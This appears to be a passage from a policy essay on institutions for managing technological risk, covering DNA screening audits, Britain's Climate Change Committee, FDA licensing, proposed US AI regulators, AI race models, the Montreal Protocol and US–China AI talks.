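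Congress should write the law to account for the heavier burden that audits place on small companies, but that burden is not a reason to reject the law. If an audit costs $100,000 a year, it adds $1 to each order for a company that fills 100,000 orders a year and $20 for one that fills 5,000. The government could pay for small companies' audits and give them free screening software, so that they could meet the same standard without being driven out of the market.

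## What bodies could hold a society to this policy?

A DNA screening law protects people only while a government keeps paying for audits and punishing companies that cheat. That support tends to fade as people forget the last scare, as it did for flood protection in New Orleans, and a later legislature can cut off the money, as Congress did to the Office of Technology Assessment. To last through years without a scare, a policy needs a body with a clear mandate, secure funding, independence from the people it judges, and some power to make them act.

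Very few bodies have all four. Nielsen suggests an "AI Safety Watch", a blog that would analyse every AI safety incident and eventually build a database of them. It would be cheap to run and independent, but companies could ignore it. A government ministry has money and legal power, but its priorities can change with each election.

### Britain's Climate Change Committee

The UK has tried to solve this problem for climate policy. The Climate Change Act of 2008, which only a handful of members of parliament opposed, set a legally binding target of cutting emissions by 80% from 1990 levels by 2050. Parliament raised the target to net zero in 2019. No minister in office in 2008 would have to answer for a failure in 2050, so the Act divides the period into five-year carbon budgets, each a legal limit on the country's total emissions. The process has four steps:

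1. The Climate Change Committee, a small group of independent experts with its own analysts, recommends a level for the budget.
2. Ministers propose a level and parliament votes on it, about 12 years before the budget starts. Ministers who depart from the advice have to publish their reasons.
3. The government publishes its policies for meeting the budget.
4. The committee reports to parliament every year on progress, and the government has to reply by a fixed date.

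The sixth budget, which parliament approved in 2021, limits emissions to 965 million tonnes for 2033 to 2037, or an average of 193 million a year. The country emitted more than 400 million tonnes in 2024. The long notice gives companies time to plan. It also makes a strict budget easier to pass, because most of the politicians who vote for it won't have to meet it.

The committee can't order anyone to do anything, but ministers have usually found it awkward to reject its advice in public. They adopted its recommended level for each of the first six budgets. In 2011 the Treasury resisted the fourth budget, and the cabinet accepted it only with a promise to review it later. The review left it unchanged.

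The committee can only criticise the government, but the courts have provided some enforcement. In 2022 the High Court ruled the government's net zero strategy unlawful, partly because the minister had approved it without enough information about how much each policy would contribute. In 2024 the court ruled against the replacement plan too. Campaign groups brought both cases, so the Act's legal duties let people outside government enforce its promise.

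The committee's influence on targets is much better established than its effect on emissions. The UK met its first three budgets, and by 2024 its emissions were about 54% below their 1990 level. But a recession and the pandemic made the budgets easier to meet, and cheap gas had begun to replace coal long before 2008. Germany, which had no comparable committee until 2020, cut its emissions by about 48% over the same period, though the collapse of East German industry accounts for some of that cut.

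It also has less influence on policies than on targets. In 2024 it found credible plans for only about a third of the cuts needed to meet the country's 2030 goal. Ministers have supported airport expansion despite its warnings. They also control its budget and appointments, and left it without a permanent chair from 2023 to 2025. A later parliament can undo the arrangement. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act, which her party had supported in 2008.

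The same Act also covers preparation for floods, heat and other effects of climate change, but sets no numerical targets for this work. The committee has repeatedly reported that preparation is too slow, but these reports have had far less effect than its advice on emissions. Preparation is also harder to measure and depends more on local government, so the lack of targets may not fully explain the difference. Still, this is the closest thing to a test of what a legal target adds, because the same committee advised the same governments on both. The result is discouraging for differential technological development (DTD), since many defences look more like flood preparation than like emissions cuts.

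A committee for DTD would therefore need targets that somebody can check. Pandemic planning already has one. In 2021 the G7 countries endorsed a goal, which isn't legally binding, of having vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. A government could put the goal in law, set intermediate limits of, say, 250 days by 2030 and 150 by 2035, and have an independent committee run surprise drills. If a drill took 300 days in 2031, ministers would have to publish a plan to close the gap, and campaigners could sue if they didn't.

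### Regulators that license products

A licensing regulator has the power that the Climate Change Committee lacks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market until its maker proves it is safe and effective. Congress required proof of safety in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. It added proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Congress passed both laws in response to visible harm, but they have since protected people from drugs whose dangers nobody had seen.

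Requiring a licence changes what companies research. A drug company can't earn anything from a new drug until it has evidence that the drug is safe, so it pays for trials that it might otherwise skip. The regulator doesn't have to estimate a tax rate or wait for an accident. Fees from companies provide nearly half of the FDA's budget, which makes it less dependent on Congress but more dependent on the industry it regulates.

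Licensing delays some useful products and keeps others from ever reaching the market. The economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law, although it had begun to fall earlier. A licensing body also judges only what companies submit, so the FDA can't make anyone develop a good vaccine. A committee with a target for vaccines could at least embarrass a government that hadn't paid for any.

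### Did safety agencies slow growth?

Between 1970 and 1972, the United States set up agencies to regulate the environment, workplace safety, road safety and consumer products. Productivity growth also slowed around 1970. According to the economist Robert Gordon, American total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 0.64% a year from 1970 to 2014. Over fifty years, productivity would multiply by about 2.5 at the earlier rate and 1.4 at the later rate.

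The economist Tyler Cowen called this slowdown the Great Stagnation. Nielsen thinks it may instead be the start of a "Great Realignment", in which societies give up some growth in return for better ways of managing risk. He points out that leaded petrol, asbestos, the insecticide DDT and CFCs all entered the market with little oversight, while new products in many fields now face much tougher checks. If he is right, societies have been solving his version of the alignment problem for half a century.

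Safety rules seem to have slowed productivity growth. The economist Wayne Gray compared 450 American manufacturing industries and estimated that environmental and workplace safety rules caused about 30% of the slowdown in their productivity growth in the 1970s. That is a large effect, but other causes account for the remaining 70%, and these rules affected manufacturing more heavily than most of the economy.

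Gordon's own explanation is that the most important inventions, such as the internal combustion engine and refrigeration, can happen only once, and that most of them spread between 1870 and 1970. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found a related pattern in computer chips, where doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. No safety agency has to license a new chip, so regulation can't explain much of that increase. Oil prices also roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which hurt productivity in many countries at once.

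American productivity growth then recovered to about 1% a year between 1994 and 2004, with all the new agencies still in place. Nielsen could reply that the recovery came from computing, which those agencies barely touched. But then the slowdown would depend on which industries were inventing things, as Gordon argues, as much as on safety rules.

So the Great Realignment probably explains less than half of the slowdown. Productivity figures also make the trade look worse than it was, because they leave out most of the benefits of clean air. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Clean Air Act produced about $22 trillion of benefits between 1970 and 1990, mostly in longer lives and better health, at a cost of about $0.5 trillion. The agency was judging its own work, but even the low end of its range, $5.6 trillion, is more than ten times the cost.

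Nielsen's claim that institutions changed is better supported. But the new agencies dealt mainly with harm that people could already see or measure, such as smog and car crashes. They extended the safety loop to more kinds of harm without making anyone responsible for harms that hadn't happened yet.

### The AI regulators before Congress

Three bills in Congress in early December 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department for the most advanced AI. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would let the government block dangerous models but differ in who tests the models and how much the law requires.

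| Bill | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Sets safety standards and can block a model's release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |

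The MONITOR Act is the closest to the FDA's system. It would give existing practice a legal basis, since the Trump administration already prevents some releases. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) said in August 2026 that the administration was doing this regularly on "unspecified criteria". With a published standard, companies would know what they have to achieve, and outsiders could see when officials make an exception.

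A licensing system depends on having enough capable staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about OpenAI's proposed framework, in which the release requirement would bind only as far as the federal AI centre had the capacity to keep up. If five developers each released six models a year and one team needed ten weeks to test a model, the regulator would need six teams working almost all year. With only two teams, it would have to delay most releases or approve them without proper tests.

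Money is therefore as important as legal power. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an earlier draft from the FRONTIER Act's original sponsors would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the existing federal testing body, $100 million a year. That is ten times the most it could receive in 2026. Bullock still thought the draft would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws, so states could keep some protection if a later president neglected the federal regulator.

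That could easily happen. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. All three bills would put the new regulator in the same department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. Congress could borrow a rule from the British committee and require the regulator to publish its assessment of each model, and a secretary who overruled it to publish the reasons.

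These bodies mainly restrain risk rather than promote protective technology. Hashim and colleagues describe no fund for vaccines and no purchases of defensive software in any of the bills. A licence does give developers a reason to improve their own safeguards, since they earn nothing from a model that fails its tests, and the SAFE AI Act's liability clause adds to that reason. But like liability, a licence would mostly produce safety technology for the developer's own models, and would do little for a hospital that needs defences against other people's AI.

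A regulator can sometimes force an industry to develop protective technology. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within a few years, although no car on sale could meet the standard. Carmakers won delays, but most had fitted catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. The converters needed unleaded petrol, so the rule also helped remove lead from petrol. The SAFE AI Act would similarly let its regulator set standards that models don't yet meet. This approach works best when engineers have a rough idea of how to succeed, as they did with exhaust gases, but nobody has an equally good idea of how to control a superintelligent system.

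The SAFE AI Act also has the only provision that directly concerns timing. Its regulator could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing them, and keep a specified level of human oversight. As Hashim and colleagues note, this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. The regulator could also tie the limit to how well other organisations can defend themselves. For example, it could let developers release a model that is much better at finding software flaws only after tests showed that hospitals and power companies were installing fixes quickly enough. That would give AI companies a commercial reason to help those organisations improve their defences. The bill's published outline doesn't require the regulator to use the power this way. Most of the Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed, though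 the secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

### A public purpose inside a company

A company can also write a public purpose into its control structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of those directors, and the trustees may not directly hold shares in the company. Anthropic's filing to go public sets no end date for the trust's power, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's share structure.

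According to the filing, the seven co-founders also hold a single share, through a company they own, that carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything except the trust's directors. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

Together these rules protect Anthropic from shareholders who want it to take more risks for profit. The trustees have less of a conflict of interest than the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on OpenAI's value. But the trust chooses directors and doesn't run the company, and its terms can be amended. It also has no authority over other developers, so it can't stop a rival from building what Anthropic declines to build.

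OpenAI's history shows that a board's legal powers may have little force in a crisis. In November 2023 the board of its controlling nonprofit, which had no duty to maximise profit, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. The board had not explained its decision well, and a better-prepared board might have held out. But any board would find it hard to direct a company against its commercial interest when the staff own valuable shares. Anthropic's trust has yet to face such a test in public.

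### Capture, caution and concentrated power

Any of these bodies could come to serve the industry it watches, which economists call regulatory capture. This can happen without bribery, because companies know more than officials do, employ officials' former colleagues, and care about each decision far more than the public does. The US aviation regulator, for example, let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, because of a flaw in new flight-control software, killing 346 people. AI regulators should expect the same problem, since it can arise even in an industry whose customers are so alert to danger.

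The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. The White House has now given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, but a private auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

Supporters of private verification think competition can help. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, called for a market of independent verifiers that are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition could make auditors cheaper and more skilled, but if developers choose their own auditors, it also rewards the least demanding ones. ARI argues that no independent market exists yet, so the government should do the verification first and hand it over only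 gradually.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a partial solution. Factories there paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI regulator could do the same, although repeating a test of a model's dangerous abilities is harder than measuring smoke, and there are few qualified auditors.

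Rules that favour large companies can also slow the development of protective technology. An article in Lawfare warns that early regulation keeps out newcomers, who are more likely to try disruptive ideas, some of which could be safer designs. Applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models would help, since few small firms can afford to train them.

Excessive caution is the opposite failure. People blame an official who approves something that kills, but seldom notice the harm from a refusal. For example, delaying a nuclear reactor can keep coal plants running, and one widely used estimate is that coal power kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so a ten-year delay during which coal plants run instead would cause about 2,000 deaths. A regulator responsible only for reactor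 safety has no reason to consider those deaths. In 2024 Congress told the US nuclear regulator to change its mission statement so that licensing wouldn't unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

Better mandates may not be enough. The FDA began approving some drugs faster after AIDS patients protested at its headquarters in 1988. A vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist has no patients to protest, so a body responsible for differential technological development would need someone on its staff whose job is to argue for defences that are being delayed.

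Finally, a body strong enough to stop dangerous technology could abuse that power. An administration that can block a model without giving reasons can also punish a company for criticising it. A September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026) and signed by groups including Consumer Reports, asks for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. That is reasonable, but giving the government this power makes it more important to have clear criteria and a way to appeal to a court. Nielsen also worries that DTD, by assuming that the cure for technology is more technology, gives more power to the people who understand and build it at the expense of everyone else. Adding some ordinary citizens to the committee would reduce this imbalance only slightly, because they would still depend on the experts' account of the danger.

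### Can surveillance be made safe?

All of these bodies have to know what people are doing. Bostrom's 2019 paper described an extreme case, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, and software checks the recordings for signs that someone is building a weapon. He recognised the danger of tyranny, but thought such a system might be the only protection if any small group could destroy a city.

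Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He has suggested "provably beneficial surveillance" as an alternative, though he calls it speculative. Such a system would monitor a hazard in a way that lets people verify that it does nothing else. In a 2018 talk, Garfinkel similarly looked for ways to increase the benefits of surveillance without increasing its drawbacks. A dog that sniffs luggage for explosives does roughly this, because it can detect a bomb without revealing the bag's other contents.

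Cryptography can do something similar with data. In the encrypted DNA screening described earlier, the screening service never reads the order. For AI, a chip could regularly record a short digital fingerprint of the model it is training. The developer would give an inspector the fingerprints, which reveal nothing useful about the model. The inspector would then pick stretches of the training at random and have a secure computer repeat them, to check that they match the fingerprints and stay within the legal limits. If a developer had cheated in 5% of the stretches, checking 60 would catch the cheating 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). The inspector wouldn't need to see the rest of the training, but would need some way to know that the developer had declared all its chips.

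However, the proof can show only that software follows a rule, not that the rule is a good one. Apple ran into this problem in 2021, when it announced a system to detect known images of child abuse on customers' phones before they uploaded them. Apple had designed the system to reveal nothing about other pictures, but security researchers objected that a government could demand that it add other images, such as political ones, and that users couldn't inspect the encrypted list. Apple delayed the system and abandoned it the following year. DNA screening has the same weakness, since publishing its list of hazards would help attackers, but a list of dangerous genes is much less useful to a dictator than a list of forbidden pictures.

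Watching everyone also produces too many false alarms. Suppose a system monitors 100 million people, ten of whom are planning an attack. It detects 99% of real plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 100,000 innocent people along with the ten, so roughly one alarm in 10,000 would be real. Investigators would have to check each alarm, which would expose the private information that the encryption was supposed to protect.

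In *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013), the law professor Neil Richards argues that being watched also changes the relationship between citizens and the state. People need privacy to explore unpopular ideas, and a government that holds information about its critics can blackmail them or prosecute them selectively for unrelated offences. Encryption would reduce the risk of blackmail and selective prosecution if it worked, but people who don't trust or can't follow the mathematics may censor themselves anyway.

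These objections are much weaker against monitoring a few suppliers of dangerous equipment than against monitoring people. A company that orders DNA or runs a huge data centre expects some inspection, and false alarms are manageable with thousands of customers instead of millions. Narrow monitoring wouldn't catch an attacker who needs no special equipment, the case that worried Bostrom most. It would also need protection against a government that wanted to widen it. A law could require several independent bodies, including one appointed by opposition parties, to approve every addition to the list of hazards, and let a court examine the list in secret.

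## Can rival firms and countries adopt it without falling behind?

A national regulator has no power over companies abroad. If the United States made its AI developers finish their safeguards before building more capable models, Chinese developers could overtake them in the meantime. Companies in the same country have a similar worry about each other when the law lets them choose whether to finish safeguards first.

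Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers compete for a $100 billion market that a disaster would destroy. If both put protection first, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is no disaster. If only one races, it has a 90% chance of winning, but there is a 20% chance of disaster. If both race, they are equally likely to win, and the chance of disaster is 30%. The table shows each developer's expected earnings in billions of dollars, with the first developer's listed first.

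| | Second developer puts protection first | Second developer races |
|---|---|---|
| First developer puts protection first | 50, 50 | 8, 72 |
| First developer races | 72, 8 | 35, 35 |

Each developer earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and earn $35 billion instead of the $50 billion they would earn if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A $30 billion fine for racing would solve it, but a promise to put protection first would not, because each developer would gain by breaking the promise.

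If a disaster would also cost each developer $200 billion, racing against a cautious rival is worth only $32 billion. Each developer will then put protection first if it trusts the other to do the same. If it expects the other to race, it will race too, because it expects to lose $25 billion by racing and $32 billion by holding back. The developers no longer need a fine, but they need a way to check on each other. Convincing rivals that a disaster would be terrible for them can therefore make cooperation much easier.

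*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the claim that a country becomes more secure by moving ahead without safety measures. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Secrecy also makes it harder for each side to check what the other is doing.

### When does a laggard cut corners?

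*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that each want to be first to use a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. Both learn more about it over time, and a state that masters it completely can use it safely. Until then, a state can wait, use a cautious version, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version gives a state its best chance of winning, but it also carries the highest risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. The model uses "enmity" to measure how bad a state considers its rival's victory, with 1 meaning as bad as a shared disaster.

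A simplified case shows how enmity affects the choice. Suppose a state will certainly lose if it waits, but has a 20% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it uses its technology now. Using it makes sense if enmity is above 0.1 / (0.2 + 0.1), or one third. If a worse technology gives only a 5% chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, enmity has to be above two thirds.

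In the full model, the laggard may also catch up by waiting. Stafford and colleagues find that the laggard cuts corners when enmity is high and its less advanced technology works fairly well. In that case, catching up reduces the danger because the laggard can compete using a version it understands better. When enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, it holds back until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one.

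Stafford and colleagues warn against generalizing from this result to the view that other countries should sometimes help a laggard. They think reducing enmity may work better, and in their model it never increases the risk. The model assumes that each state knows how advanced the other is, which is optimistic for secret military research.

There is some evidence that people behave like the laggard in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Governments have more to lose than participants in an experiment, so the result is better evidence of the temptation to develop unsafely than of how often a government would give in to it.

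Making a technology safer can also lead to riskier use. Suppose the most powerful version of a state's technology has a 25% chance of causing a disaster and the cautious version has a 5% chance, so the state uses the cautious one. If researchers reduce the 25% to 15%, the state may switch to the powerful version, raising the chance of a disaster from 5% to 15%. In one low-enmity example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, neither state uses its most powerful version early in the race if the risk is above about 20%, but both use it at every stage if the risk is below about 17%.

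Further safety improvements do reduce the danger once states are using the powerful version anyway, which is more likely when enmity is high. In other cases, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might wait to share safety work until it makes a large difference. Researchers could also improve a less powerful technology so that states choose it instead. This second option seems better, because withholding a safety improvement requires researchers to guess correctly how several governments would respond to it.

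### Rewards or penalties?

Developers could try to influence each other without waiting for a government. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies this with an evolutionary model in which developers tend to copy whoever is doing best. Safe developers move at a speed of 1 and reckless ones at a higher speed, *s*. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a reckless winner has a probability *p* of losing everything in a disaster.

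If everyone is reckless, the prize arrives *s* times as fast, so developers as a group do better as long as *s* × (1 − *p*) is above 1. When *s* is 1.5, the risk *p* must be below 33%. But recklessness spreads even at much higher risks, because a reckless developer takes the whole prize from a safe one and shares it with another reckless one, while a safe developer gets a share only against another safe one. Safety spreads only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, developers would all be better off being safe, but they copy the reckless ones.

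Safe developers can penalise a reckless one by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it, which slows both sides down. They can also reward other safe developers by sharing knowledge or staff. Safe developers who completely halt a reckless rival, even by halting themselves, have the advantage at any risk above 33%. A reward has to speed up the recipient more than it slows the giver. If a developer gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to another's, the threshold for safe developers who reward each other falls from 78% to 44%.

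Han and colleagues find that penalties usually reduce reckless development at least as well as rewards when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Rewards do better only when they slow the giver a lot but speed up the recipient by much more. When the risk is below 33%, strong penalties can suppress fast development that would have left developers better off, while rewards don't. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when it is clearly dangerous.

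This advice is less convincing for the worst hazards, because a disaster in the model ruins only the reckless developer. With *s* at 1.5, a 30% chance of disaster counts as acceptable in the model. That may be reasonable for a product failure that bankrupts one company, but not for an engineered pandemic. When most of the harm would fall on other people, governments have reason to use penalties at much lower levels of risk.

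### When a warning speeds up a rival

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the affected systems. Competitors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had built a model that could find such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing".

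*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. A warning helps defenders, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may take the warning as a sign that it is falling behind and speed up. An advanced laboratory stays silent more often because it has a bigger lead to lose.

In Ding's main example, 70% of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced, and the rival gains by speeding up if it thinks the laboratory it faces is more than 60% likely to be advanced. The table shows the results of three policies. Its last column compares the chance of an accident under each policy with the chance if nobody could send warnings.

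| Policy | Advanced laboratories that report a danger | Other laboratories that report one | Rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in chance of accident (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings, moderate reward | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| Public warnings, larger reward | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |
| Moderate reward, with a confidential channel as well | 31% | 33% | 8% | −0.159 |

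Raising the reward brings in more warnings, but it also makes the rival speed up every time, so the larger reward does more harm than good. The best reward in the example is smaller than both the original reward and the raised one. With no outside reward, a laboratory warns only if the warning reduces its own risk from a shared accident by more than the rival's response increases it, so voluntary warnings make an accident less likely.

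The confidential channel lets a laboratory warn defenders without alerting its rival. In the example, it reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, but adding it makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report a danger use it. The others can warn publicly because the rival now holds back. If the rival sped up more often, advanced laboratories would switch to the confidential channel, and the remaining public warnings would come from laboratories that the rival had no incentive to race.

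The numbers in the example are invented, and Ding notes that no one can tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Reports made through the confidential channel also have to stay secret, which may be difficult when software companies and government agencies all need to know about a flaw. Still, a government could set up such a channel cheaply. The government would need to reward confidential reports as well as public ones, and an oversight body would need access to both. Otherwise, a company could use confidentiality to hide a danger from the public after the fix was ready.

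### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Countries have sometimes worked together to replace a hazardous technology, most successfully when they replaced CFCs. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

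The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It disputed the evidence that they were harmful but promised to stop production if reputable research showed a danger to health. It also began looking for substitutes. The US government banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978. When further rules looked unlikely around 1980, DuPont cut back its research. It had identified promising chemicals for refrigeration, but they would cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal.

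In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely each spring. The following year, DuPont said it could supply substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and endorsed an international limit on CFCs. American rules alone would have given foreign producers an advantage. DuPont probably also expected to be ahead of its competitors in substitutes, and CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

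In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. DuPont still opposed a complete phase-out in early March 1988. Later that month, an international scientific panel reported that ozone was declining over the Northern Hemisphere, and within ten days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments then tightened the treaty, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996.

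The treaty also made it costly to stay out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country earns $50 million a year from exporting refrigerators and would have to spend $30 million a year to make them without CFCs. If members buy 40% of its exports, staying out costs it only $20 million, so it has no financial reason to join until their share rises above 60%. Each new member therefore gives the remaining countries more reason to join.

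The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply with its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, but China and India initially refused to join because they needed cheap refrigeration and had done little to cause the problem. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich countries have since contributed more than $4 billion to the fund.

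Every country has joined the treaty, and together they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. A UN-backed assessment published in 2023 projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That estimate depends on a model of what would have happened without the treaty, but scientists can directly measure the decline of CFCs in the air.

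Those measurements also expose cheating. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Many of the substitutes for CFCs were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to reduce those too.

### What AI and biotechnology lack

The United States probably wasn't in a prisoner's dilemma over CFCs. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting them would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country made cuts, or about $3.6 trillion if others joined. The exact figures depend on how the agency valued lives saved far in the future, but the gap is so large that acting alone was clearly better than waiting.

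AI and biotechnology share some of the conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol and lack others.

| Condition for CFCs | Advanced AI | Dangerous biology |
|---|---|---|
| A few companies made most of the supply | True of the best models and chips, but anyone can copy a model once its developer releases it | Partly true of custom DNA, but not of laboratories |
| Industry could develop a safer substitute | Only for some uses | Screened DNA, and weakened viruses for some research |
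| Scientists could measure the damage early | Only for smaller harms, such as hacking | Rarely |
| Outsiders could detect cheating | Large data centres are visible, but better training methods aren't | Small laboratories are easy to hide |
| The main producers could afford to stop | No, AI is the developers' main business | Yes for most companies, which have safer products |
| Trade limits could put pressure on outsiders | Yes, through chips | Partly, through DNA and laboratory equipment |

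The biggest obstacle for AI is probably the lack of a safe substitute. DuPont could sell refrigerant with or without CFCs, but nobody can offer a government a safe product that does everything a superintelligent system might do. The number of developers is another problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 study that found 72 projects to build human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to compete at the frontier, so an agreement among a few companies would still cover most of the immediate danger.

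DNA screening is much closer to the CFC case, because honest customers already have a cheap substitute in screened DNA. Countries could agree to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and to sell DNA-making machines only to countries that require screening. A fund could pay for screening in poorer countries. The agreement would not catch a government that made dangerous DNA in secret. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining it.

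### Protection that a country can adopt alone

A country can install air filters or fix its software without its rivals' cooperation. Sandberg cites the Mohists, followers of the Chinese philosopher Mo Zi during the Warring States period, as an early example. They tried to dissuade rulers from attacking their neighbours, but they also developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack. They wanted to make aggressive war impractical even if rulers ignored them.

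Protective work also delays a company much less than restraint does. If a company's computing power doubles every year, giving 5% of it to protective work sets the company back by about four weeks, while pausing for a year sets it back by a year. Even four weeks might matter in some races. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. But a government could pay for the protective work, or require it of every company in the country.

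A country can't safely adopt a defensive technology alone when doing so looks like preparation for attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that rivalry is most dangerous when states can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and attackers have the advantage. Missile shields are the classic case, but biodefence has the same problem. In 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how to defend against it. American officials considered this defensive, but a rival government that found out would have had good reason to be suspicious. Similarly, an AI system that finds flaws in a country's own power grid could also find them in another country's.

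A government can reduce this suspicion by choosing defences that are useless for attack, such as air filters, and by sharing the others, for example by publishing vaccine recipes. Sharing is harder with software flaws, because another country could exploit them before everyone has installed the fix.

A country that invested only in its own defences would also remain exposed to any weapon that is much easier to build than to stop. Nielsen thinks self-replicating machines could plausibly be such a weapon.

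### What have the United States and China agreed?

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists two commitments on AI among the written outcomes. The countries would hold an AI dialogue to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

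The White House published matching commitments, but it called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, analysts saw no major breakthrough in the summit but thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

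The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their agreement on AI is known mainly from what officials said afterwards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

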